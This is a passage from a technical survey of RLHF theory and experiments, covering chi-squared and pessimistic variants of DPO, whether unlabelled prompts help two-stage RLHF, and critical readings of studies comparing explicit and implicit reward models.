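| Preferences | Pessimistic (Zhao and colleagues) | Optimal | $D^2_{\pi^*}\log N/(\beta\varepsilon)$ |
| Rewards | Pessimistic (Ji and colleagues) | Optimal | $XYC^{\pi^*}/(\beta\varepsilon)$ |
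| Rewards, $H$ steps | Q-learning | Optimal | $e^{H(H+1)/\beta}H^8XYC^{\pi^*}/(\beta\varepsilon)$ |
| Rewards, $H$ steps | Pessimistic Q-learning | Optimal | $H^7XYC^{\pi^*}/(\beta\varepsilon)$ |

*Beyond Pessimism* (Zhang, Chen and Jiang, 2026) proves a fast rate for two-player games with neither pessimism nor an exponential factor, including games in which the payoff is the probability that one response beats another. The data must cover every policy that either player might switch to while the other plays its equilibrium policy, so covering the equilibrium alone is not enough.

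### Chi-squared preference optimization

Two-stage RLHF can in principle use any of these penalties, since its second stage accepts any reward function. DPO is less flexible because a separate uncertainty penalty for each response is usually not linear in the features. The pessimistic policy is then not log-linear, so a log-linear DPO model can't represent it. One alternative is to change the penalty on the policy.

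The chi-squared penalty grows with the average density ratio $\bar C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)]$, averaged over prompts. Let $e$ be the root-mean-square error of the fitted reward under the reference policy, after the best shift for each prompt. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the error in any policy's estimated value is at most $e\sqrt{\bar C(\pi)}$. If the second stage maximizes fitted reward minus $\frac\beta2\bar C(\pi)$, then for every comparison policy $\pi$, the learned policy's shortfall in plain reward is at most

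$$\frac\beta2\bar C(\pi)+e\sqrt{\bar C(\pi)}+\Big[e\sqrt{\bar C(\hat\pi)}-\frac\beta2\bar C(\hat\pi)\Big].$$

The bracketed term is at most $e^2/(2\beta)$, however poorly the data cover $\hat\pi$. Choosing $\beta=e/\sqrt{\bar C(\pi)}$ makes the whole bound $2e\sqrt{\bar C(\pi)}$, which is of order $\sqrt{\bar C(\pi)\log N/n}$. A KL penalty can't cancel the error this way because $\bar C(\hat\pi)$ can be exponentially larger than the KL divergence.

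Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, turn this idea into a direct method. They use a mixture of the chi-squared and KL penalties, for which the optimal policy satisfies

$$r(x,y)=\beta\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)+\text{a function of the prompt}.$$

Chi-squared preference optimization is DPO with this expression in place of the usual implicit reward. The logarithm keeps every probability positive, so the formula holds for every response. The method's guarantee bounds the unregularized gap and has the form derived above. It assumes that implicit reward differences are bounded and that the policy class contains the optimal policy for the mixed penalty. Log-linear policies generally violate the second assumption even if the reward is linear, because the expression includes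 the density ratio as well as its logarithm.

With rewards between 0 and 1, no response can become more than $1+1/\beta$ times as likely as under the reference policy. In the example at $\beta=0.05$, this limits C to 0.1 percent of responses, whatever its fitted reward, instead of 69 percent. The limit also applies to rare responses that are excellent. The same $\beta$ therefore restricts the policy much more here than with a KL penalty, so comparing this method with DPO at equal values of $\beta$ would be misleading.

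Zhao and colleagues prove that a learner judged on the chi-squared objective itself needs only order $\log N/(\beta\varepsilon)$ comparisons. The bound has no coverage coefficient, and the learner doesn't need a pessimistic reward, because the target policy also has to stay near the reference. In their linear simulations with observed rewards, they compared three reference policies with different coverage. The errors remained different under a KL penalty but were nearly equal under a chi-squared penalty once the samples were large.

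### DPO with a supervised-loss term

Zhihan Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, keep the KL penalty and make the reward adversarial. The learner looks for a policy that does well under the worst reward that still fits the labels:

$$\max_\pi\min_r\Big\{\eta\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi r-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}r-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})\big)+L_R(r)\Big\}.$$

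The baseline policy $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is needed because comparisons don't determine the absolute level of rewards, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the pessimism. For linear rewards with a norm bound, one can swap the maximum and the minimum. The closed form then solves the maximization over policies, and substituting DPO's implicit reward cancels the normalizer. What remains, up to a constant, is

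$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi)-\eta\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}\log\pi(y\mid x).$$

The extra term is the ordinary supervised loss on responses from the baseline. In practice, the loss uses the preferred responses in the dataset, so training needs no sampling from the current policy. A two-stage learner could solve the same problem, but it would need the normalizer $Z(x)$ to fit its reward, so the direct form is easier to compute here.

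If each response has its own score, setting the derivative for C to zero shows that

$$\pi(C)\le\pi_{\text{base}}(C)+\frac{k}{\eta n},$$

where $k$ is the number of comparisons that C won. In the example with 10,000 comparisons and one win, taking $\eta=0.01$ and the reference as the baseline limits C to about 1 percent. The supervised term also pulls A and B towards equal probabilities, but this lowers their fitted reward difference by only about 0.04, and the policy still almost always prefers A to B.

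The guarantee requires only that the data cover the comparison policy, relative to the baseline. With $\eta$ of order $1/\sqrt n$, the regularized gap is also of order $1/\sqrt n$, which is slower than the rate of Zhao and colleagues at a fixed temperature. The guarantee also assumes that the reward class contains the true reward, that the swap is valid and that training finds the optimum.

When the baseline is the reference policy, the supervised term equals the forward KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi)$, up to a constant. Changing the direction of the divergence does not by itself make a learner pessimistic. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability*, replace the usual penalty in the objective with the forward one, but their learner still subtracts an explicit uncertainty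 penalty from observed rewards. The method of Zhihan Liu and colleagues is pessimistic because it adds the supervised term to the loss that fits the labels, where the term changes the implicit reward.

If adding the supervised term improves a language model's results, pessimism may not be the cause, because supervised training on good responses also helps on its own, as it did in Pan and colleagues' experiments. A test of the theory would have to vary how well the comparisons cover poor responses and check whether the supervised term helps more when coverage is worse.

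## Do prompts without preference labels help the two-stage method?

Prompts without preference labels make no difference to the two-stage method when the reward and the policy share features and the second stage reaches its optimum, which is the setting where most of the bounds apply. They can help if the policy class is too small, if the policy and the reward have different features, or if training stops early.

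Prompts cost less to collect than preference labels. One public dataset, LMSYS-Chat-1M, has a million prompts from real users with no preference labels. The second stage can train on all of them because a fitted reward model can score the responses. Plain DPO can't use them because its loss needs a winner and a loser for every prompt.

### Three sources of error

Li, Xu and Yu (2023), in *Policy Optimization in RLHF*, compared DPO with two versions of the two-stage method. One version trains the policy on the labelled prompts, but on its own responses rather than the annotated ones. The other trains it on a larger set of new prompts. For $\beta=0$, their Proposition 1 bounds the unregularized gaps by

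$$G(\hat\pi)\le2\varepsilon_r+2\varepsilon_s,\qquad G(\tilde\pi)\le2\varepsilon_r+2\varepsilon_s+2\varepsilon_a,$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the two-stage policy trained on labelled prompts and $\tilde\pi$ is the DPO policy. Here $\varepsilon_r$ is the largest error of the fitted reward, $\varepsilon_s$ is the error from averaging over a finite sample of prompts, and $\varepsilon_a$ is the error from averaging over a finite sample of responses. New prompts are supposed to reduce $\varepsilon_s$.

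The extra term for DPO is a mistake. Li and colleagues treat DPO as if it maximized the fitted reward over only the two responses in each comparison. But DPO's loss comes from the closed form, which accounts for every possible response. With shared features, DPO returns the exact optimum of the second stage, so it has no error from sampling responses.

Li and colleagues define the prompt term, $\varepsilon_s$, as a worst case over all policies and all rewards between 0 and 1. If prompts vary continuously, as in their experiments, one of these rewards is 0 at every sampled prompt and 1 everywhere else. Then $\varepsilon_s=1$ for any number of prompts, and the bound gives no guarantee. They call their analysis "quite basic", and it is more useful as a list of possible errors than as a comparison of methods.

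### The bandit experiments

In the linear experiments, a prompt is a number $s$ between 0 and 1, and there are four responses, $a=0,1,2,3$. The reward has weights 1 and 2 on the features

$$\phi(s,a)=\Big((a+1)\cos\pi s,\ \tfrac{1}{a+1}\sin\pi s\Big).$$

The policy used either these features or a version with sine and cosine swapped. Each learner had 20 comparisons, and one also had 200 new prompts. A third experiment used lists of 50 numbers as prompts, ten responses, and small neural networks for both the reward model and the policy. Here the learners had 50 comparisons and up to 500 new prompts. All experiments used $\beta=0.01$ and a uniform reference policy. The table shows unregularized gaps, averaged over ten runs without the best and worst.

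| Experiment | DPO | Two-stage, labelled prompts | Two-stage, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, shared features | 0.087 | 0.069 | 0.065 |
| Linear, different features | 0.487 | 0.283 | 0.269 |
| Neural networks | 0.435 | 0.323 | 0.186 |

The differences in the first row must come from optimization, so they are not evidence against the equivalence of the two methods. The reward models ranked only 60 to 80 percent of the training comparisons correctly, so the labels were not separable and the loss had a finite optimum. All three learners should therefore have returned the same policy. Li and colleagues instead interpret the row as showing a benefit of extra data.

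That is plausible at such a low temperature. The policy parameter is the reward parameter divided by $\beta$, so the true reward corresponds to a policy parameter of $(100, 200)$. Li and colleagues trained the policies using AdaGrad with a step size of 0.1. AdaGrad's steps get smaller over time, so even with a constant gradient it moves a parameter by only about $0.2\sqrt t$ in $t$ steps. Reaching 200 would take about a million steps.

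In the second row, no policy in the class is optimal at every prompt, but by direct calculation one comes within about 0.08 of the optimum, so most of DPO's gap was avoidable. The two-stage method improved on DPO by 0.219. Only 0.014 of that came from new prompts, and the rest came from maximizing the fitted reward on prompts that already had labels.

The neural networks benefited more. New prompts account for 0.137 of their 0.250 improvement, and most of that 0.137 came from the first 100 new prompts. With fifty prompts in a 50-dimensional space, a flexible network can still behave in many ways on other prompts.

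### When extra prompts change nothing

With shared features, the exact second-stage policy is optimal for the fitted reward at each prompt separately, so changing which prompts go into the average can't change the policy. The remaining error comes from the fitted reward, and prompts without labels can't reduce it because they contain no information about what annotators prefer.

If the labelled prompts don't determine the policy completely, adding prompts without labels wouldn't help. Suppose that, at every labelled prompt, all responses have the same value along some feature direction $v$. Then the second stage can't determine the policy's parameter along $v$ from those prompts. The comparisons use the same responses, so they don't determine the reward along $v$ either. Extra prompts would only train the policy on an arbitrary part of the reward model.

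### When extra prompts help

When a policy class is too small to fit every prompt, the best policy in it depends on the mix of prompts. Suppose 60 percent of users want a detailed answer and 40 percent want a short one, and the kind of answer a user wants has a reward 1 higher than the other. Suppose also that the policy has a single parameter, which sets the same probability of a detailed answer at every prompt. On average, detailed answers have a reward advantage of $0.6-0.4=0.2$. At $\beta=0.1$ with a uniform reference, the best policy in the class gives detailed answers with probability $\sigma(0.2/0.1)=0.88$.

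A learner that knows the rewards but sees only a sample of prompts will get the mix of prompts slightly wrong. On average, its regularized value is 0.026 below that of the best compromise with 20 prompts, 0.003 below with 200 and 0.00025 below with 2,000.

In practice the learner must also estimate the two reward differences from $n$ labels, and this matters more. For large $n$, the two-stage method's shortfall is about $3.2/n$ if the second stage uses only the labelled prompts and $2.7/n$ if it has unlimited prompts, so extra prompts remove about a sixth of the error. DPO's shortfall is about $2.6/n$ plus a constant 0.0001, so with up to a few thousand labels it does better than the two-stage method does without extra prompts.

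Extra unlabelled prompts help much more if the labelled prompts have the wrong mix. Suppose 40 percent of the labelled prompts call for a detailed answer, when the right share is 60 percent. With unlimited labels, a second stage trained on those prompts gives detailed answers 12 percent of the time and has a shortfall of 0.152, compared with 0.146 for DPO. Training the second stage on unlabelled prompts with the right mix eliminates its shortfall, because the reward model is correct for both kinds of user.

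This example also shows a limit of Shi and colleagues' result for the case where the reward class is correct but the policy class is too small. Two-stage RLHF is guaranteed to do at least as well as DPO only if its second stage averages over the right prompts. In this example it did not, and it did slightly worse than DPO.

**A policy with more features than the reward** can have the opposite problem. Suppose citing a source always raises an answer's reward by 1, so the reward needs only one feature, while the policy has separate parameters for every prompt. The policy class contains the optimal policy, but training on one prompt doesn't change the policy on any other. DPO and a second stage that uses only labelled prompts therefore both leave the policy at the reference on every unlabelled prompt. At $\beta=0.5$, if the reference cites a source half the time, the regularized gap on each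 of those prompts is 0.22. The reward model learns from the labelled prompts that citing a source raises the reward, so a second stage that includes unlabelled prompts can train the policy to cite sources on those prompts too.

Separate parameters for each prompt are an extreme case, since even this second stage then improves the policy only on the prompts it trains on. In a neural network, training on one prompt partly carries over to others, so a moderate number of new prompts may be enough.

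The choice of prompts can also matter when optimization is inexact, because training follows different paths on different prompts. But then training longer on the original prompts might work as well, as it should in the first row of the table.

### The prompt-sampling term in the two-stage bound

The two-stage proof by Nika and colleagues includes the prompt-sampling term mentioned earlier, which is unnecessary with shared features. This term is of order $\sqrt{\log(6/\delta)/n}$ because the second stage reuses the $n$ labelled prompts. With $m$ independent prompts it would become $\sqrt{\log(6/\delta)/m}$, and increasing $m$ would make it arbitrarily small without new labels.

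As printed, the term is too small to matter much. With $\delta=0.05$, $n=10{,}000$ and $d_R=1{,}000$, it is 0.022, while the reward-estimation term $\sqrt{d_R/n}$ is 0.32 before multiplying by coverage.

For richer policies, however, the printed term is too small. The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which requires the policy to be chosen independently of the prompts used to evaluate it. Nika and colleagues note that their guarantees need independent data for the two stages, and suggest splitting the dataset in half. This makes the fitted reward independent of the second half, but the second stage still uses that half to choose its policy. A valid bound has to hold for every policy in the class at once, so it generally grows with $d_P$. For example, a policy with separate parameters for each prompt can be perfect on the labelled prompts and no better than the reference policy elsewhere.

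Unlabelled prompts are more useful than the printed bound suggests, because they reduce an error that can grow with the policy's dimension and make it unnecessary to split the labels. Using only half the labels for the reward model would increase its estimation error by about 41 percent.

### Do explicit rewards generalize better than implicit ones?

These benefits depend on the reward model being accurate on prompts without preference labels. In the original DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues left open how well DPO generalizes to new kinds of data compared with learning from an explicit reward. Their initial results suggested that it does about as well as PPO.

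Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, using three open-weight models, Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B. They trained an explicit reward model and a DPO model on the same comparisons, then measured how often each scored the preferred response higher. The comparisons came from UltraFeedback, Chatbot Arena (where users vote between two models' answers) or HH-RLHF (human judgments of conversations with an AI assistant). They tested each trained model on held-out data from its training source and on data from five other sources.

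On held-out data from the same source, both kinds of reward averaged about 77 percent accuracy. On the other sources, the explicit reward averaged 66.3 percent and the implicit reward 63.5 percent. The explicit reward was more accurate on average for all nine combinations of model and training set. In separate tests with Gemma-2B, it was also more accurate when only the prompts changed, from Reddit posts to news articles, and when only the responses changed.

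A later study, *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, found that the result depends on what changes. It covered six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, trained on either UltraFeedback or RewardMATH, a set of correct and incorrect solutions to math problems.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same source | 75.2% | 64.6% |
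| UltraFeedback | Same responses, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Same source | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | General chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Explicit rewards generalized much better to new wording, but not to new subjects. In a simpler test, models learned to prefer four responses that expressed agreement over four that expressed disagreement. When the researchers paraphrased the responses, the explicit reward still ranked every pair correctly, while the implicit reward ranked only about 2 percent correctly.

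The proposed explanation is that implicit rewards rely too much on particular tokens. In a network with a frozen internal representation $h$ and one-token responses, the explicit reward is $u^\top h_{x,y}$. All responses share the weight vector $u$, so training on one response also changes the scores of responses with similar representations. A language model has a separate vector $U_y$ for each token. Its normalizer cancels when two responses are compared, so the comparison depends on $(U_{y^w}-U_{y^l})^\top h_x$, and training moves only the vectors of the two tokens compared. Two tokens that never appear in training therefore keep equal implicit rewards. According to Theorem 2 of the paper, accuracy on such pairs is exactly 50 percent, however good the representation is.

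The explicit and implicit reward models use the same network, but they don't share features in the linear theory's sense. With a 4,096-dimensional representation and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the explicit reward has 4,096 parameters and the implicit one has about 205 million.

With longer responses, accuracy can fall below 50 percent. Making one token more likely at a position makes the alternatives less likely, including those a paraphrase would use, so training can lower the reward of a good answer that is worded differently. The researchers also ruled out two other explanations for the gap. Removing the reference policy from the implicit reward didn't close it, and neither did training the explicit reward on the representations of intermediate tokens.

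The evidence on new subjects is less consistent. In the table, the implicit reward trained on UltraFeedback was ten points ahead on mathematics and code. But when Lin and colleagues trained Gemma-2B on the same dataset and tested it on the reasoning part of RewardBench, which supplied some of the table's test data, the explicit reward scored 83.0 percent and the implicit reward 71.7 percent. The models and training settings differed, so it isn't clear which result is more typical.

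New wording is probably the more important case for the second stage, because the policy writes its own responses and many new prompts will resemble the labelled ones in subject. The trained policy is still a token-by-token model with the same weakness as DPO's. But it gets scores on many differently worded responses, so it extrapolates less from the pairs that annotators saw.

### Can DPO use new prompts too?

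DPO needs preference labels to use new prompts. To create them, the current policy generates several responses to each prompt and a reward ranks them. The policy is then trained on the resulting pairs with the DPO loss. Lin and colleagues tried this with Gemma-2B, sampling eight responses to each new prompt and using the highest-scoring as the winner and the lowest-scoring as the loser. The scores came from either an explicit reward model or DPO's implicit reward, both trained on UltraFeedback. The table shows length-adjusted win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval.

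| Source of labels | Original model | After DPO | First round on new prompts | Second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit reward | 5.9% | 10.1% | 13.6% | 13.9% |
| DPO's implicit reward | 5.9% | 10.1% | 11.0% | 11.1% |

Labels from the implicit reward add no new information about annotators' preferences. In the earlier example with two responses, DPO learned from a 70 percent preference and picked the first response with probability 0.845. If its implicit reward labels new comparisons at random, choosing the first response with probability 0.7, refitting gives the same policy. If it always labels the higher-scoring response as the winner, as Lin and colleagues did, the policy's probability of picking the first response keeps rising towards 1. This has the same effect as lowering $\beta$ and might account for some of the one-point gain in the second row. Labels from the explicit reward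 have this sharpening effect too, so the 2.7-point difference between the rows is better evidence that the explicit reward ranked responses more accurately.

Other DPO-style losses use unlabelled prompts without ranking responses. HyPO, from Song and colleagues, can estimate its KL penalty on these prompts. *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (2024) adds a supervised term like the one in the previous section, and this term also needs no labels if the responses come from the reference policy. Both terms limit how far the policy drifts on new prompts, but neither provides information about which responses people would prefer.

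The version of DPO that gained most from new prompts therefore fitted a reward model, sampled from the policy and trained on the scores. This is two-stage RLHF with the DPO loss in place of PPO, and it loses most of DPO's simplicity.

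## Do controlled experiments behave as the bounds predict?

Results from controlled experiments mostly match the theory's predictions about which method should do better, but few experiments measure how the error depends on $n$, $d$ or $\beta$. With small language models, two-stage RLHF did better when researchers restricted the policy network, and online DPO did better when they restricted the reward model. Simulations with log-linear policies measure the regularized gap, but none compares the two methods while varying the reward and policy dimensions separately.

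### Restricting one network at a time

Shi and colleagues tested their predictions about misspecified classes with GPT-2-Large, a 774-million-parameter language model. They first fine-tuned it on 5,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about safe and helpful answers. An existing reward model, GPT2-Large-Harmless, served as the true reward, so they could score any response exactly. They trained on 10,000 prompts, evaluated on 2,000, and ran every experiment with three random seeds.

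For stability, the second stage used a regression instead of PPO. Training samples two responses from the current policy and minimizes $(\Delta r-\Delta\hat r)^2$, where $\Delta r$ is their difference in reward and $\Delta\hat r$ their difference in implicit reward. By the gradient formula given earlier, the expected gradient of this loss is $-4\beta\,\nabla J$ when $r$ is the true reward, so this is a sound way to maximize the penalized reward. The method was compared with online DPO, which also used fresh pairs and received the exact preference probabilities implied by the true reward.

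| Restriction | Reward used by RLHF | Trainable part of the policy | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | True reward | Whole network | RLHF, more clearly at larger reward scales |
| Policy | True reward | Second half of the blocks | RLHF |
| Reward model | Learned, training only the last block and scoring layer | Whole network | Online DPO |
| Both | Learned, training only the last block and scoring layer | Second half of the blocks | Online DPO |

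Shi and colleagues plot these results without stating the size of the gaps. The directions match their propositions, but each row has another possible explanation.

In the first row, both methods have the same optimum in theory, so the difference probably comes from training speed, as both stopped after three rounds of training. The researchers multiplied the reward by 0.4, 1 or 4. If two responses' rewards differ by 1 before scaling, the scaled difference $\Delta r$ is 0.4, 1 or 4. At the start of training the implicit rewards are equal, so the regression's gradient is proportional to $\Delta r$, while online DPO's is proportional to $\sigma(\Delta r)-\frac12$, which is 0.10, 0.23 or 0.48. Making the reward ten times larger therefore makes the regression's gradient ten times larger, but online DPO's less than five times larger.

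The same difference in speed could contribute to the gap in the second row. Comparing that gap with the unfrozen network's gap at the same reward scale would isolate the effect of freezing half the network. It is also unclear how restrictive the freezing was, since more than 300 million parameters remained trainable.

In the last two rows, online DPO had better information than RLHF because it received true preference probabilities for its own new responses, while RLHF relied on a reward model trained on an existing dataset. A cleaner test of the prediction for weak reward models would train ordinary DPO and the reward model on the same fixed comparisons.

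### From 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons

A second experiment by Shi and colleagues did use the same comparisons for both methods. They trained an explicit reward model and a DPO model on between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons and evaluated them on another 2,000. In one version of the task the labels marked the better answer, and in the other the safer one. All models reached at least 85 percent accuracy on their training data. As the training set shrank, the explicit reward outperformed DPO's implicit reward on both tasks.

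Shi and colleagues take this as support for their theorem on sparse rewards, but the theorem requires a sparse true reward and an $\ell_1$ penalty. The experiment didn't establish that the true reward was sparse, and it didn't use the penalty. The result fits equally well with the finding that implicit rewards rely too much on particular tokens. It also can't distinguish the predicted rates, because a score for ranking held-out pairs doesn't measure either error directly. Over this range, an error proportional to $1/\sqrt n$ would fall by a factor of 3 and one proportional to $1/n$ by a factor of 9.

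The training settings may matter too. Both models used a learning rate of 0.0001, but when $\beta$ is small, DPO's implicit reward changes more slowly than an explicit reward at the same rate. The researchers did not tune the settings extensively, and they trained the reward model for six epochs instead of three on the largest safety dataset.

The experiments use one small model, one family of datasets and responses of at most 256 tokens, so they leave open whether the advantage persists with more data or a stronger starting model. This second test also compares the learned rewards, not the policies that a second stage would produce from them.

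### Summarization with and without a reward model

Swamy and colleagues prove that the two methods agree when the reward and policy classes match, yet two-stage training usually performs better in practice. To find out why, they gave both methods the same starting model, human comparisons and DPO loss. They used Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and about 93,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries.

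Ordinary DPO trained directly on the comparisons. The two-stage method fitted a reward model to the same comparisons, then sampled 25 summaries of each post from the policy. The reward model's highest- and lowest-scoring summaries formed a new pair for the DPO loss. Each version was trained with three seeds, and GPT-4o judged the results on 600 test posts.

The two-stage method's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher. With 600 posts, the standard error of a win rate near 50 percent is about 2 points, so the gap is unlikely to be noise. The two-stage method also did better when scored by an estimate of the regularized likelihood instead of GPT-4o's judgments.

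Their preferred explanation is the earlier hypothesis that the second stage considers only policies that are optimal for simple rewards. They expect this restriction to help when a good judge of summaries is simpler to learn than a good writer of them (a generation–verification gap).

In support, they found that a reward model much smaller than the policy was almost as good at picking the best of several summaries as one of the same size, and a much larger one was no better. Dimension alone would predict more error for larger reward models, since Pythia's internal representation grows from 2,048 numbers in the 1.4-billion model to 4,096 in the 6.9-billion model, which would raise $\sqrt{d_R/n}$ by 41 percent. Either better features offset the extra parameters, or parameter count is a poor measure of what the reward model has to learn.

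A purely statistical explanation is harder to square with the results on sample size. The 10-to-12-point gap in win rate stayed roughly constant as Swamy and colleagues reduced the number of comparisons. If DPO were behind only because it estimates more parameters, the gap in regularized value should shrink as $n$ grows. Win rates aren't proportional to regularized value, so the constant gap isn't decisive, but it looks more like a result of misspecification or of a difference in how strongly the two methods penalize departures from the reference policy. Swamy and colleagues reply that the reward model may itself become more complex with more data, and that the gap should vanish only when there is enough data to determine the generator completely. That is possible, but it makes their hypothesis difficult to test by varying $n$.

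### The rival explanations

Swamy and colleagues considered five other reasons why two-stage training might win.

| Possible reason | Argument or test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh samples contain new information | The reward model that labels them learned from the same comparisons | They add no information about human preferences |
| DPO fails to stay near the reference | Use the same form of regularization for both methods | The gap remained |
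| Extra samples make optimization easier | Nearly triple the second-stage data with new prompts | Almost no improvement |
| Reward models make better use of varied data | Draw all responses from the starting model, with GPT-4o as annotator | A further round with a reward model still improved the DPO policy |
| Reward models generalize better to new data | Compare explicit and implicit rewards on data from the same source | The explicit reward was already better there |

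The fourth test is weaker evidence than it appears. The two-stage method only matched ordinary DPO when it began from the original model. It did better when it began from the finished DPO policy, which also became the new reference. In the log-linear case, a second round with the same reward $r$ and the same $\beta$ changes the policy from $\pi_{\text{ref}}e^{r/\beta}$ to $\pi_{\text{ref}}e^{2r/\beta}$, up to normalization. One round from the original reference with $\beta/2$ would produce the same policy. The gain might therefore come from a weaker overall penalty, and a second epoch of ordinary DPO with the original reference doesn't control for this.

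The two methods perform equally well when both learn from the starting model's own summaries. This also suggests that the source of the responses explains part of the gap in the main experiment, where the human comparisons involved summaries from many different policies. The generation–verification hypothesis doesn't obviously predict that the gap would disappear in this case.

The methods differed in more than their training data. For two-stage training, Swamy and colleagues multiplied the model's token scores by 10 before computing probabilities, to match a sampling temperature of 0.1 (which controls the randomness of generated text and is separate from the KL temperature). The same nominal $\beta$ of 0.05 therefore imposed a different penalty in each method. Always labelling the highest-scoring summary as the winner also makes preferences sharper than the annotators' own.

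### Two tasks on which the gap closed

If the generation–verification hypothesis is right, the two-stage advantage should disappear when writing is no harder than judging. Swamy and colleagues first tested this with two-word summaries. GPT-4o supplied the training preferences and judged the summaries of 6,000 test posts. A round with a reward model raised the DPO policy's win rate by only about 1 percentage point.

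In the second task, the true reward was ROUGE-L, a score for how many words a summary shares, in order, with a human-written reference. A perfect reward model would have to learn the reference summary for every post, and a policy that had learned the same summaries could copy them. Again, a round with a reward model did not raise the score. An extra epoch of ordinary DPO raised it slightly, so the policy had not reached its limit.

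Both outcomes fit the hypothesis, but simpler explanations are possible. Sampling at temperature 0.1 may leave little variety among two-word summaries. If two candidates differ in one token, and the model gives the two tokens odds of 5 to 3, this temperature raises the odds to 165 to 1. All 25 samples are then identical 86 percent of the time, which leaves the reward model nothing to rank. Longer summaries have more places to differ. For ROUGE-L, the learned reward may have been poor, because it had to predict overlap with a text that wasn't in its input.

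*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* challenges the idea that implicit rewards are less accurate because the model must also learn to generate. On the Hamiltonian-cycle task mentioned earlier, the language model never generated a correct cycle, yet its implicit reward ranked 99.3 percent of held-out pairs correctly, compared with 98.0 percent for the explicit reward, both averaged over three seeds. This is good evidence against that explanation, but the experiment compared only the rewards, so it doesn't show which method yields the better policy.

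### Simulations with log-linear policies

The experiments by Han and colleagues come closest to the setting of the bounds. They simulated DPO with a known reward and computed the regularized gap for different numbers of comparisons. In one problem, each response had its own parameter. Another used a linear reward and a log-linear policy, with features built from a prompt vector $x$, a response vector $a$ and their elementwise product. In both, the reference policy strongly favoured a few responses.

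They compared four ways of choosing pairs:

- the design that minimizes the trace in their error bound, computed with the true parameter;
- the same design computed with the reference policy's parameter, which is available before any labelling;
- pairs chosen uniformly;
- pairs chosen according to the reference policy's probabilities.

The first two had nearly identical, small gaps. Uniform sampling needed more labels, and sampling from the reference did badly. In the problem with separate parameters, the gap for reference sampling hardly shrank as the number of labels grew.

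That last result doesn't follow from the large-sample theory. Suppose the rewards are small compared with $\beta$, so that the optimal policy is close to the reference, and let $p_i$ be the reference probability of response $i$. For uniform pairs, and also for pairs chosen in proportion to $p_ip_j$, the trace in the bound is

$$\mathrm{tr}\big(I\,\Sigma_D^\dagger\big)=\frac{(d-1)\big(1-\sum_i p_i^2\big)}{2\beta^2}.$$

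The two designs should therefore end up with about the same error. They probably differ because the formula starts to hold much later when pairs come from an uneven reference. Until then, DPO can greatly overrate rare responses, which pessimism prevents.

The reported simulations don't include a two-stage method or systematically vary $d$ or $\beta$. With these shared features, a two-stage method would return the same policy as DPO, so adding one would test only the optimizer.

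*LatentCP-DPO* (2026) varies the dimension $d$ for a pessimistic version of DPO that learns from rankings of several responses. The method uses labelled rankings to build a set of plausible rankings for each unlabelled prompt, then fits the policy to the worst case in that set. The experiment used a synthetic problem with four responses per prompt and $d=1$, 4 or 8, and varied the number of unlabelled prompts, $n$, while keeping the labelled data fixed. As $n$ grew, the regularized gap first fell at a rate consistent with $1/n$, then levelled off above zero, because more prompts reduced the estimation error but couldn't remove the bias from pessimism. The curves therefore don't test how DPO's error depends on the number of comparisons.

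### An experiment that would test the two dimensions

None of these experiments tests Nika and colleagues' prediction about $d_R$ and $d_P$. Freezing layers or changing the model size alters the features and the training path as well as the number of parameters. A small simulation could avoid this by giving the policy 100 features $\psi$ and making the true reward depend on 10 fixed combinations of them, $\phi=M\psi$. With a few hundred possible responses, one could compute the regularized gap exactly.

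Comparing four learners would separate the effect of the method from that of the dimension. The table gives the large-sample prediction $d/(\beta n)$ at $\beta=0.1$ and $n=1{,}000{,}000$, assuming that rewards are nearly equal and that pairs are drawn from the optimal policy.

| Learner | Fitted parameters | Predicted regularized gap |
|---|---|---|
| Two-stage, reward linear in $\phi$ | 10 | 0.0001 |
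| DPO restricted to $\theta_{\text{ref}}+M^\top\omega/\beta$ | 10 | 0.0001 |
| Two-stage, reward linear in $\psi$ | 100 | 0.001 |
| Unrestricted DPO | 100 | 0.001 |

On every dataset, the first two learners should return the same policy, and so should the last two. If the rates printed by Nika and colleagues described the actual errors, the errors of the first and last learners would cross at $n=d_P^2/(\beta^2d_R)$, which is 100,000 comparisons here and 4,000 at $\beta=0.5$. Running the simulation from 1,000 to a million comparisons at several temperatures would test this. Repeating it with 30 and 100 reward features would show whether the advantage shrinks as $d_R$ approaches $d_P$.

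The same design could test the generation–verification hypothesis. With ten possible tokens, there are only 1,000 three-token responses, so exact calculation is still possible for a policy that chooses one token at a time. The experiment would keep the number of reward features fixed, vary response length from one to three tokens, and measure how many more comparisons DPO needs at each length.

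## Do the measured gaps between PPO and DPO match the theory?

The measured gaps match the theory only loosely. PPO has outperformed DPO in the main language-model comparisons since 2024, but often by less than the effect of changing the dataset. The theory allows for such a gap but doesn't predict its size, and the experiments violate several of the theorems' assumptions at once.

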